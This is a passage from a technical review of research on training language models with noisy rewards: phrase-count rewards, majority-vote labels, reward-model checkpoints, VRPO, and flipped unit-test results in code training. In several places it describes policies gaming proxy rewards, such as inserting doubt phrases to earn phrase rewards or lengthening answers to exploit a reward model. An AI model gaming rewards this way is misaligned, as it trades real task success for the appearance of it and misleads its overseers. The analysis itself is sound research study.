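Lv and colleagues offered a different explanation for Qwen's tolerance. They suspected that many responses with wrong answers contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does some good. To test this, they removed the answer check and rewarded the policy for phrases typical of careful reasoning.

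They chose 40 phrases that appeared often in the responses of a policy trained on clean rewards, including "we know that", "let me check" and "therefore". In their example code, the reward is the share of the 40 phrases that occur in the response, minus a penalty for repeated sequences of 20 words, with a minimum of zero. A response with 12 of the phrases and no repetition earns 0.3, whether or not its answer is right.

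With this reward alone, Qwen-2.5-7B peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500, less than six points below the clean result. Its accuracy then declined. The policy kept returning to reasoning it had already finished and reached the 4,096-token limit before stating an answer. In one example, it kept reasoning after it had found the correct answer.

The choice of phrases may have contributed to the decline. The list includes "wait", "alternatively", "try again" and "not correct", which a response that solves the problem directly does not need. A policy can earn the reward for these phrases by expressing doubt about its own work. The repetition penalty did not prevent this because the policy worded each new pass differently. The decline is a case of overoptimization, with the phrase count as the proxy reward and the correct answer as the gold reward.

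### Whether training only activates earlier learning

Lv and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly brings out reasoning the model learned in pretraining and adds little new knowledge. The flipping experiment gives this only limited support, because the calculation with J predicts that a policy can learn at a 40% flip rate even if the reasoning in its wrong answers is worthless.

The phrase experiment is better evidence, because the policy improved greatly without anyone checking its answers. However, the phrases came from a policy trained on correct rewards, so the choice of phrases carried some information about correctness. If responses with more of these phrases are also more often right, counting phrases acts as a weak verifier.

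The low starting score is also hard to interpret, since a model may score 5% because it cannot solve the problems or because it does not present its answers as the program expects. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, scored 0.0% on MATH-500 with one common prompt template. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 21.2% with that template and 33.0% with Qwen's own template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most of the seven popular papers they examined on reinforcement learning for language models reported much lower starting scores than the official figures for the same models.

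Training can correct the format without improving the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only for using the right format, and its accuracy on MATH-500 improved by about 29%. Better formatting could also explain part of the rise from 5% to over 70%. It is unlikely to explain all such gains, because rewarding correct answers worked better than rewarding format in that study, and accuracy on MATH-500 kept rising after most responses had the right format.

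Qwen models may also have memorized part of MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Memorization could explain why weak rewards appear to work so well on that test. It may also be relevant to an apparent conflict at J = 0, where random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points in another study in their survey, but Lv's general-purpose Qwen-2.5-7B failed to learn at 50% flips. Other researchers attribute the gain from random rewards to how the training algorithm limits its updates, or to the strength of the model, and the question remains open.

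*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) avoided the problem of memorization by randomly generating new arithmetic problems. On these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little or nothing from random or incorrect rewards. With correct rewards, it surpassed the original model's best result from sixteen attempts, which counts against the stronger form of the activation claim.

The most direct test is to change what a model learns before reinforcement learning and see whether its tolerance of label noise changes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers trained one version on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and left another as it was. They fine-tuned both on the same 43,500 problems, either with full reasoning traces or with final solutions only. They then ran reinforcement learning with wrong reference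 answers for 70% of the training problems.

Under this noise, the version with both the extra mathematical text and the reasoning traces improved most. The version with the extra text but only final solutions improved modestly. The version with reasoning traces but no extra text did not improve meaningfully, and neither did Meta's instruction-tuned model. A wrong reference answer is a milder error than a flipped reward because it rewards only the wrong responses that match it. Learning at 70% noise of this kind therefore does not contradict the 50% boundary for flips.

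Rahman and colleagues also found that Qwen models tolerated a great deal of noise in mathematics and science but much less on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. What a model has learned about the subject therefore seems to matter more than which company made it.

These results support the claim that tolerance depends on earlier training, but they cast doubt on whether reasoning phrases are valuable in themselves. Rahman and colleagues had a language model judge whether the steps in each response supported its answer. In mathematics, Llama often reached correct answers through steps that did not justify them, and it fitted wrong labels almost as easily as right ones. Counting reasoning phrases cannot detect such steps, because "therefore" can precede a conclusion that does not follow.

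### Reward models from one training run

In the second half of their paper, Lv and colleagues replaced the answer check with a learned reward model. They used HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset of 40,500 open-ended questions, each with two responses that several annotators had compared for helpfulness. They used 38,500 of the questions for training and 2,000 for validation.

Their reward model differs from the usual Bradley-Terry model. They labelled the more helpful response in each pair 1 and the other 0, and trained the model to predict these labels by minimising the squared error. A good response therefore gets a 0 if the other response was slightly better. The best prediction for a response is the probability that it was the preferred one in its pair, which may be close to 0.5 for many responses.

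They obtained different levels of noise by saving copies of the reward model, called checkpoints, during training. Earlier checkpoints had learned less and made more errors. The best checkpoint was 85% accurate, and they also used checkpoints with accuracies of 75% and 65%. The paper is inconsistent about the source of these differences. Its introduction attributes them to the size of the training set, but the caption to the accuracy curve says that the models were checkpoints from the training run.

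Using checkpoints produces errors that a real reward model might make, rather than artificial flips, and keeps the architecture and data the same. But other properties change along with accuracy. The variance of the scores on a validation set fell from 0.194 for the 85% model to 0.116 for the 75% model and 0.067 for the 65% model, because the weaker models gave more scores near 0.5.

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B for 200 steps with each reward model. The policy reasoned about the question before giving its answer in a separate part of the response, and the reward model scored only the answer. To evaluate the policies, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the answers of two policies to the same 200 questions. The best reward model could not serve as a gold reward, since a policy may have learned to exploit its preferences. GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders to offset any bias toward the first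 or second position. Three graduate students also compared the answers. They declared fewer ties than GPT-4o but reached similar overall results.

The net win rate is the share of questions on which one policy wins minus the share on which it loses. According to GPT-4o, the results were as follows:

| Comparison of reward models | Net win rate of the first |
|---|---|
| 85% accurate against 75% accurate | 4 points |
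| 85% accurate against 65% accurate | 25 points |

With 200 questions, a net win rate of 4 points means eight more wins than losses. The standard error is roughly 5 to 7 points, depending on the number of ties, so the two policies could be equally good, or the first could be better by more than ten points. The experiment shows that the 75% model was not drastically worse, but not that the two are equivalent. The 25-point gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

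Lv and colleagues give two possible reasons for the poor result with the 65% model. It makes errors in 35% of cases, compared with 15% for the 85% model, and its scores vary less. They could not separate these effects because they had no reward model with high accuracy and low variance, or the reverse.

The experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) suggest that both accuracy and score variance matter. The reward model whose scores varied most across the policy's own responses raised the proxy reward most, but it was too inaccurate to raise the gold reward equally well. The most accurate reward model was not always the best to train on either. Lv and colleagues instead measured variance across a validation set. Their measure includes differences between questions, so it does not show how clearly a reward model separates responses to the same question.

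An earlier study, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), trained policies from the T5 family of small language models on reward models with different accuracies and amounts of training. Reward models of moderate accuracy gave the best results, which the study attributed to overfitting by the more accurate ones. In the experiments by Lv and colleagues, however, the most accurate reward model never did worse than a less accurate one. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which tested reward models broadly, concludes that successful RLHF requires good accuracy but also depends on how the reward model fits the rest of the training setup.

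### Adding phrase rewards to low scores

Every reward model made errors, so Lv and colleagues tried to compensate with the phrase reward. If the reward model scored an answer below 0.5, they counted the phrases in the policy's reasoning and added one tenth of the resulting phrase reward to the score. They call this calibration, which usually means making scores match real probabilities, but their method does not do that.

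For example, if the reward model scores an answer at 0.30 and the reasoning contains 20 of the 40 phrases without repetition, the phrase reward is 0.5 and the new score is 0.35. A score of 0.60 would not change. Because the bonus is at most 0.1, it mostly changes the order among responses with low scores. It also raises the scores of responses that deserved their low score. Lv and colleagues accept this because these responses may still contain useful reasoning. They left the opposite error, a high score for a poor answer, as an open problem.

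With the bonus, the 65% model trailed the 85% model by 8 points instead of 25. The bonus also improved the policy trained on the 85% model. The variance of the scores fell slightly in both cases, so higher variance cannot explain the gains.

The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B trained successfully only with the bonus. With the original reward models, its responses grew longer and then shrank to a few tokens. Adding the bonus led it to produce extended reasoning, provided the reward model was sufficiently accurate.

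It is less clear that the bonus works by offsetting the reward model's false negatives. Lv and colleagues chose its weight based on response length. A weight of 1 hardly changed the length, but a weight of 0.1 made responses much longer. They don't explain why the smaller weight had the larger effect. GPT-4o and the human judges both looked for informative answers that covered everything the user needed, so part of the improvement may come from more detailed answers. A control that rewarded longer reasoning regardless of the phrases used would help separate the two explanations.

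### What the two halves can say about each other

Lv and colleagues conclude that the robustness they saw in mathematics persists in open-ended tasks, though to a lesser degree. Their experiments show some tolerance of reward errors in both settings, but the two designs differ too much to tell whether it is weaker in open-ended tasks.

| | Mathematics | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the errors | Random flips of all rewards for a question | Whatever the reward model had not learned |
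| Reward | 0 or 1 | A continuous score |
| Best condition | Answer check with no added flips | Reward model with 85% accuracy |
| Evaluator | Comparison with a reference answer | GPT-4o and three people |
| Reported result | Peak accuracy during training | Win rate between two finished policies |

The two setups differ most in their kind of error. The flips are random, while a reward model's errors are usually systematic and sometimes exploitable. The drop between the reward models with 75% and 65% accuracy could come from the policy exploiting such errors, from a weak reward signal, or from both.

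The results also measure different things. The mathematics results show how much of the improvement over the starting model survives the noise, whereas a win rate between two trained policies does not show whether either improved on the starting model. This could matter at these accuracies. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than the starting model, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Those judges compared answers with a reference, so the figures do not transfer directly to HelpSteer3. Converting a reward model's accuracy into an equivalent flip rate also requires further assumptions.

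Finally, a reward model's accuracy can change as the policy changes, whereas a 40% flip rate stays at 40%. Lv and colleagues measured accuracy before policy training, on responses already in the data set, but by step 200 the policy may be writing answers unlike any of those. Outside reinforcement learning, Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a strong model's. If a reward model deteriorates similarly, the "75% accurate" label applies to the start of training and may be a poor guide to the errors that shaped the finished policy.

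## Majority-vote labels and a learned dialogue reward

Reward errors also arise without an experimenter injecting them. In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) trained policies with two natural sources of error. For mathematics and science questions, they replaced the reference answer with the answer a model gave most often. For dialogue, they used a learned reward model. They call the first setting "rule-based", because a program still compares each answer with the label, and the second "model-based". In both, they compared PPO and GRPO with VRPO, their variant of PPO, which changes the value model so that reward errors do less harm.

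### Answer keys made by voting

A majority-vote label costs no human effort. A model answers the same question several times, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label.

Zhu and colleagues used such labels in two ways. In the training-time runs, the model answered each of 39,000 mathematics problems five times, and the researchers kept the 31,209 problems on which at least three answers agreed. They then tested the trained policy on separate benchmarks. In the test-time runs, the model answered each benchmark question 32 times, and the policy trained on those questions and was then scored on them.

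The errors in majority-vote labels follow the model's own mistakes. If a model tends to overlook a case and answer 12 instead of 15, most of its votes go to 12, and 12 becomes the label. In their experiments, by contrast, Lv and colleagues flipped math rewards for random questions, regardless of which answers the policy tended to give.

Taking more votes corrects only some of these errors. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates sampling error, which shrinks as the number of votes grows, from cases where the model's most likely answer is wrong, which no number of votes can fix. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority label is then wrong in about 32% of cases with five votes and about 13% with 32 votes. If the model picks the right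 answer only 40% of the time, the label is correct in about 32% of cases with five votes but only about 13% with 32. The test-time labels are therefore more stable than the training-time labels, but not necessarily more accurate.

### Why a wrong label can give correct rewards

Suppose the true answer is 15 and eight responses end in 12, 12, 15, 7, 9, 20, 31 and 40. The majority-vote label is 12, which is wrong. Both responses ending in 12 get a reward of 1 when they should get 0, and the response ending in 15 gets 0 when it should get 1. The other five correctly get 0, so five of the eight rewards are right despite the wrong label.

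A wrong majority-vote label produces wrong rewards only for responses that give the majority answer or the true answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this effect a "lucky hit" in *TTRL*, the paper that introduced majority-vote rewards for training on test questions. When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The 8% of rewards that were wrong must all have come from the 63% of questions with wrong labels, so the majority answer and the true answer together made up only about 13% of responses to those questions. The model's wrong answers were widely scattered, and its most frequent answer accounted for just 16.6% of its responses on average.

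Before training, the model solved about 13% of these problems, so a verifier that rejected every response would have been right about 87% of the time, only about five points below the 92% figure. The few errors also fall on the responses that matter most. In the example above, GRPO gives each response ending in 12 an advantage of 1.73 and every other response, including the correct one, −0.58. For that question, the false-negative rate is 1 and J is below zero.

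Training nevertheless raised the model's AIME accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2%. One reason is that a correct label makes every reward for its question correct. Another is that Zuo and colleagues repeated the vote throughout training, so the labels could improve along with the policy.

Repeating the vote can also make the rewards less accurate. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and wins a larger share of the next vote. As its share grows, wrong answers become less scattered and more rewards are wrong. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 problems with majority-vote rewards. At first it kept pace with a model trained on true answers. Then its accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi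 report that in one of these runs, reward accuracy dropped from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

He et al. found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Each problem contributes only a small share of the training signal, but every problem reinforces a tendency common to all of them, such as a preferred number. With many problems, that tendency has time to grow before the policy settles on separate answers. Ding's simulations and experiments with a small language model support this account, but he did not test it on a large model.

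These results apply only partly to VRPO, because Zhu and colleagues took the majority vote only once, using the starting model before training. A popular wrong answer therefore cannot spread to more labels during training, but wrong labels are also never corrected. The 92% figure also does not carry over to the training-time runs, because requiring three of five answers to agree removes many questions with scattered answers, where a wrong label reduces reward accuracy least. When a label that passes this filter is wrong, many responses probably share the mistake.

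### How a wrong reward reaches each token

VRPO tries to limit the damage after the reward has been given, at the point where PPO turns it into advantages. PPO usually calculates a separate advantage for each token with a method called generalized advantage estimation:

δ_t = r_t + γ × V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + γλ × δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² × δ_{t+2} + …

Here s_t is the prompt plus the response so far, V(s_t) is the value model's prediction of the reward still to come, and γ and λ are settings between 0 and 1. If the reward arrives only at the last token, an error of size e in that reward changes the advantage k tokens earlier by (γλ)^k × e. If γλ is 0.95, 60% of the error remains ten tokens back and 8% fifty tokens back.

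Recurring reward errors also affect training less directly, because the value model learns from the same rewards and reproduces those errors in its predictions. Zhu and colleagues observed that under noisy rewards, PPO often gave higher advantages to tokens near the end of correct responses, which can favour longer responses, and gave credit to irrelevant tokens in incorrect responses.

A better value model can only partly correct this. If γ and λ are both 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus V(s_t). Subtracting V(s_t), which depends only on the text so far, can make updates steadier but does not change their average direction. With λ below 1, the advantages of early tokens depend more on how V changes from one token to the next. A value model that does not reproduce the reward's errors can therefore reduce their effect on early tokens, but the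 last token still receives the full error.

### The two additions to the value model

VRPO first limits how much information from the text the value model can use. An ordinary value model can base its prediction on any detail that correlates with the reward. VRPO adds an information bottleneck, a layer that compresses the text into a short list of random numbers. A small network predicts the reward from these numbers. The layer computes a mean and a standard deviation for each number, and training penalises how far the resulting distributions are from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as measured by the KL divergence.

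If the layer always outputs the standard normal distribution, the penalty is zero and the numbers carry no information about the text. To convey a feature of the text, the layer must depart from that distribution, which is worthwhile only if the feature improves the reward prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. This favours features that reliably predict the reward over incidental ones. However, the layer has no access to the true reward, so if the reward model consistently overrates long responses, length is a useful predictor and can pass through the bottleneck.

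The other addition ties the value model's internal representation to language, to stop it from adapting entirely to unreliable rewards. Zhu and colleagues attach the frozen output layer of a language model, which turns the representation into token probabilities, and add two losses. The entropy loss penalises spreading probability over many tokens, and the perplexity loss penalises giving low probability to the token that occurs. Each loss applies only where it exceeds a threshold, set so that about 80% of tokens count. The policy still trains with the ordinary PPO objective.

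### Mathematics results

The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests after training on majority-vote labels from separate problems. The averages are calculated from the scores in the paper's tables because some averages in its text don't match those scores.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | PPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 37.4% | 23.3% | 33.9% | 41.3% |
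| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.1% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4% | 59.3% | 58.4% | 63.9% |

VRPO has the highest average in every row, but with Qwen2.5-7B its gain over the starting model comes entirely from the 2024 AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.67% to 23.33%, or five more of the 30 problems. The average on the other three tests fell slightly, from 47.6% to 47.4%. The results show more clearly that VRPO avoided the large losses of PPO and GRPO, but other methods did so without VRPO's value model. Dr. GRPO, which drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, reached 39.6%, and λ-GRPO, which adjusts for response length, reached 39.8%.

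With Llama-3.1-8B, only 42.33% of the training labels were correct, and all three methods ended with lower scores than the starting model. VRPO fell the least, to 24.9%, compared with 23.9% for GRPO and 22.8% for PPO.

Test-time training did much less harm. Starting from the same fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO reached 40.3%, 17 points higher than in the training-time run, while PPO reached 39.5% and VRPO 42.4%. The number of votes may have contributed to the difference, but the test-time runs also used far fewer questions and evaluated the policy on the same questions it was trained on, so the comparison cannot isolate a single cause.

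The science scores are less informative. On GPQA, every method with Qwen2.5-7B scored below 5%, whereas Zuo and colleagues measured 31.8% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B before any training. The two groups must have posed the questions or marked the answers very differently.

Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of VRPO in the test-time setting, with these results on the mathematics tests:

| Version | Average accuracy |
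|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 39.5% |
| Bottleneck only | 38.5% |
| Language losses only | 39.3% |
| Both, one-layer bottleneck | 42.4% |
| Both, two-layer bottleneck | 42.8% |

Each part alone improves on the starting model's 37.4%, as Zhu and colleagues note, but neither improves on ordinary PPO, so the benefit appears only when the two are combined. Applying the entropy and perplexity losses to the policy instead of the value model gave 37.9%, which suggests that their placement matters. Applying them to all tokens gave 41.2%, slightly less than the 42.4% at the chosen share of 80%. Because Zhu and colleagues compared these settings on the same tests that they report, the best setting's score is probably somewhat higher than it would be on new questions.

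They repeated VRPO on Qwen3-8B with four random seeds, and the averages stayed within half a point of one another. They did not report repeated runs of PPO or GRPO, so it is unknown how much VRPO's lead varies from run to run.

The evidence that the value model filters noise is weaker. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to pick out the keywords in each response and checked how many were among the 20 tokens with the highest advantages. The overlap was 26.8% for VRPO and 24.0% for PPO, and PPO did better on two of the seven tests. They also found that VRPO's value predictions matched the returns more closely as training went on. Those returns contain the reward errors, so a close match could equally mean that the value model had learned the errors.

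### The dialogue experiment

The dialogue policy is a phone assistant that answers calls on a user's behalf. A caller might ask about a delivery, a loan or a product, and the assistant has to respond according to goals the user has set. Zhu and colleagues built a data set of such calls, Honor-Dialogue, and trained the reward model on 36,000 labelled examples. Both the policy and the reward model started from Qwen3-8B.

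GPT-4o used a fixed scoring guide to judge whether the trained policies achieved the user's objective, addressed the details of the request, and gave fluent, coherent and appropriate replies. The table gives the average of the three scores. The starting model scored 85.9%.

| Training step | GRPO | PPO | PPO with a modified reward model | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83.6% | 88.2% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
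| 100 | 48.1% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 88.1% |
| 150 | 39.1% | 52.4% | 55.5% | 85.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 48.1% | 49.8% | 83.8% |
| Final | 36.2% | 40.1% | 47.7% | 83.8% |

PPO matched VRPO at step 50 and then collapsed. VRPO held its gain until step 100 and then declined slowly, finishing two points below the starting model. VRPO therefore mainly delayed and reduced the decline. A developer who could reliably evaluate the policy every 50 steps would have done equally well by stopping PPO early, but without such an evaluation it is hard to know when to stop.

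When Zhu and colleagues applied their method to the reward model and trained with PPO, the run ended higher than ordinary PPO but still collapsed.

They attribute the collapse to response length, which grew sharply under PPO and GRPO, while the average under VRPO stayed between 94 and 95. This is consistent with the policy exploiting a reward model that overrates long answers, which other experiments have also found. But length and quality changed together, and no run held length fixed to test whether it caused the collapse. VRPO may also have been stable because its policy stayed closer to the starting model, in which case a stronger KL penalty might have a similar effect.

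Human ratings only partly support the evaluation. Four annotators scored 1,110 dialogues for fluency and coherence, averaging 4.53 out of 5, compared with 4.51 for GPT-4o. Similar averages do not establish that the annotators and GPT-4o preferred the same dialogues, and the comparison did not cover task-completion scores.

### What the benchmark leaves open

Zhu and colleagues measured how often the rewards were wrong but did not vary the error rate while keeping everything else fixed. Their results therefore cannot show how much noise VRPO tolerates, or whether its advantage grows as labels get worse. Comparing the three Qwen models does not isolate the effect of noise, because the models differ in ability as well as in the labels they produce. They also did not train a policy on correct labels for comparison. VRPO might improve PPO even with perfect rewards, in which case its lead would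 not measure robustness to noise.

The collapse in dialogue and the milder results in mathematics also do not show that learned rewards are more dangerous than majority-vote labels, because the two settings differed in task, reward scale and evaluation, and their error rates were not matched. Other researchers cannot yet fill these gaps for dialogue because the data are private, but Zhu and colleagues say they are preparing to release the dialogues, scoring guide and evaluation prompts.

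## Noise added to unit-test results in code training

In programming tasks, experimenters can set the error rate of the reward, which Zhu and colleagues did not do in their VRPO experiments. They run unit tests to check whether a program works, then flip some of the results before computing the reward. Rad and colleagues derived how this noise should affect GRPO and tested the prediction on a small model. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) varied the flip rate in small steps and also replaced the unit tests with language models that judge the code.

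### From J to the direction of an update

Rad and colleagues treat each prompt as a choice among a few typical approaches, some of which lead to correct programs and some to wrong ones. If the policy's response is correct with probability p, the average reward is q = FPR + J × p. Subtracting this from the rewards leaves an average of J × (1 − p) for a correct response and −J × p for a wrong one, the same average advantages as in PPO with an accurate value model. GRPO then divides both by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is σ = √(q(1 − q)) when every reward is 0 or 1. In a very large group, the gap between the two average advantages is therefore J/σ. Since σ is positive, the sign of J alone determines whether correct or wrong responses get the higher advantage on average.

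The next step is from advantages to probabilities. The policy gives each approach a logit, a raw score whose exponential is proportional to the approach's probability. An average update changes each logit by η × probability × advantage, where η is the learning rate. With one correct approach and one wrong one, the correct logit rises by η × p(1 − p) × J/σ and the wrong one falls by the same amount. A small change in the difference between the two logits changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

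change in p = 2η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]².

With several approaches on each side, a smaller positive number replaces the 2. If J is positive, p rises towards 1 and the policy learns. If J is negative, p falls towards 0 and the policy collapses. If J is zero, the updates average to zero, and p only drifts at random because each group contains few sampled responses.

The formula also implies that, with a perfect verifier, the policy learns fastest from problems it solves half the time. The speed is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5, where p is the success rate, so learning is more than 100 times slower at a success rate of 1% than at 50%.

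Noise with a positive J slows changes in how the policy divides its correct responses among different approaches, but does not otherwise affect them. GRPO favours whichever correct approach is already most common. If one method accounts for 60% of the correct responses and another for 40%, the first grows at the expense of the second, even when every reward is right. Wrong approaches become more evenly spread. With a negative J, correct approaches become more evenly spread instead, and the policy converges on one wrong approach.

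### Learning, drift and collapse in Qwen2.5-3B

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. They flipped each response's unit-test result independently, using separate probabilities for correct and wrong programs. After 1,410 training steps, they measured accuracy on 594 other problems and averaged it over five runs per setting. The starting model solved about 12.8% of these problems.

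| J | FPR | FNR | Final accuracy | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 points |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 points |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 points |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 points |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 points |

The direction of change matches the theory, but the collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly fast. In the formula, learning speed depends on the size of J, so the policy should change more slowly at J = −0.1 than at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating policy writes longer responses, which hit the length limit and receive a reward of zero. This would add false negatives and lower J further. Programming may also be easier to unlearn than to learn, because one bad habit, such as writing code that does not run, makes the model fail almost every problem.

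At J = 0.3, false positives reduced accuracy more than false negatives did, by 1.4 points, or about eight of the 594 problems. The table contains only this one matched pair and no measure of the variation between runs. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially dangerous. They connect the result to their prediction for late training, where the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives and 1/t with them, where t is training time. But that prediction favours the setting with only false positives, which did worse in the experiment. The policy also solves less than a fifth of the problems, so it is far from late training.

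The standard deviation is a better explanation. At a success rate of 12.8%, a verifier with only false negatives rewards about 4% of responses, so σ is 0.19 and the advantage gap J/σ is 1.56. A verifier with only false positives rewards about 74%, which raises σ to 0.44 and reduces the gap to 0.68. These values assume very large groups. With eight responses per group, about 73% of groups in the false-negative setting receive no reward and so produce no update, which brings the average gaps closer together, to roughly 0.75 and 0.60.

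Above a success rate of 50%, false negatives slow learning more than false positives do. If this explanation is right, random false positives do more harm only on hard problems, and a developer training on easy ones should expect the opposite.

### When noise changes only the speed

Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise changes how quickly the policy learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive. They estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5 as with perfect rewards. For a 25% flip rate, their formula gives exactly twice as many steps when the policy solves half of its attempts, and nearly three times as many when it solves 12.8%.

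The experiment supports the claim about speed more than the claim about the endpoint. Accuracy rose in every run with a positive J, but the noisy runs were still behind the clean ones when training stopped. Rad and colleagues take no position on what would happen with unlimited training.

The theory also assumes that each update is small and uses fresh responses from the current policy. It treats every prompt separately, although in a real model an update on one problem affects others. And it requires the policy to produce a correct response at least occasionally.

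The most important assumption is that all wrong responses to a prompt are equally likely to pass the tests. If the tests always accept one particular mistake, that mistake can have a higher expected reward than the average correct program, even though J is positive overall. This can change where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there.

A KL penalty changes the endpoint even when errors are random. The reward pushes p up, while the penalty pulls it back towards its starting value p₀. In the simplest version, the two forces balance when

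β × [L(p) − L(p₀)] = η × (J/σ) × p(1 − p) × C,

where L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds of a correct response, β is the strength of the penalty, and C is the positive number that equals 2 with one correct and one wrong approach. A lower J weakens the push from the reward, so the balance moves closer to the starting point.

For example, suppose a policy starts with a 25% success rate, and the KL penalty is weak enough that training with perfect rewards would raise it to 85%. If C stays the same, flipping 30% of the rewards would leave the policy at about 61%, however long training continued. At J = 0 the policy stays at 25%, and when J is negative it settles somewhere under 25% instead of collapsing completely. "Rate, not fate" therefore describes training without a KL penalty, which is how Rad and colleagues ran their experiments.

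### Flipping a whole group or a single response

The average effect of noise depends on J, but individual updates also depend on which rewards change together. Suppose the policy writes four programs for a problem and only the first is correct, so the true rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO then calculates these advantages:

| What the experimenter flips | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
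| The whole group | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |
| Only the second response | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Only the first response | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A group-level flip exactly negates the advantages. If A stands for the clean advantages and f for the flip rate, the expected advantages are

(1 − f) × A + f × (−A) = (1 − 2f) × A.

At a flip rate of 20%, the correct response has an expected advantage of 1.04 instead of 1.73. This shrinkage follows from the error rates, so a developer who knows them can try to undo it. Cai and colleagues tried this in mathematics with a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2.

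Response-level flips do not preserve the pattern of advantages. In the third row, the second program is wrong but gets the same advantage as the correct one, while two equally wrong programs get −1. At a flip rate of 20%, the correct response's advantage averaged over all possible flips is still 0.99, almost as high as with group-level flips. The two kinds of flips therefore differ mainly in how much individual updates scatter around that average.

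This scatter matters most for problems the policy cannot yet solve. If all responses are wrong, a group-level flip still produces no update. But with 16 responses and a response-level flip rate of 20%, the rewards differ 97% of the time, and GRPO then reinforces some wrong programs and discourages others. These effects average zero, but they cancel out only over many updates.

The example shows that a response-level flip can reward a wrong answer, which contradicts Lv and colleagues' claim that such flips would only make rewards sparser. In Rad and colleagues' experiments with response-level flips, an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1 made the policy's improvement more than a quarter smaller than with clean rewards, and at J = −0.1 the policy lost almost all of its ability. But as long as J stayed positive, noise mainly slowed training, as Lv and colleagues had expected.

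In code training, an experimenter can also flip the result of a single unit test. Suppose each problem has three tests and the reward is the share passed. If one test is flipped for all four programs in a group, the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 become 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. After normalisation, GRPO gives the same advantages as it would with the clean rewards. The advantages reverse only if at least two tests flip, which happens about 10% of the time when each test has a 20% chance of flipping. The same nominal noise rate is therefore milder when it applies to single tests than when it applies to whole groups.

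### Flip rates from 5% to 50% on short programs

Plesner and colleagues tested four noise patterns but repeated mainly the experiments with group-level flips. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The policy wrote 16 responses to each exercise, and the reward was the share of unit tests passed. For group-level flips, one random draw determined whether to reverse the test results for all 16 responses, with a new draw each time training returned to the exercise.

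Each evaluation used 90 validation problems with correct unit tests. The table averages two fixed evaluations late in training, at steps 239 and 259, so it does not favour runs that peaked briefly. The confidence intervals are for the difference from clean training.

| Flip rate | Runs | Average reward | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | – | – |
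| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 15% | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
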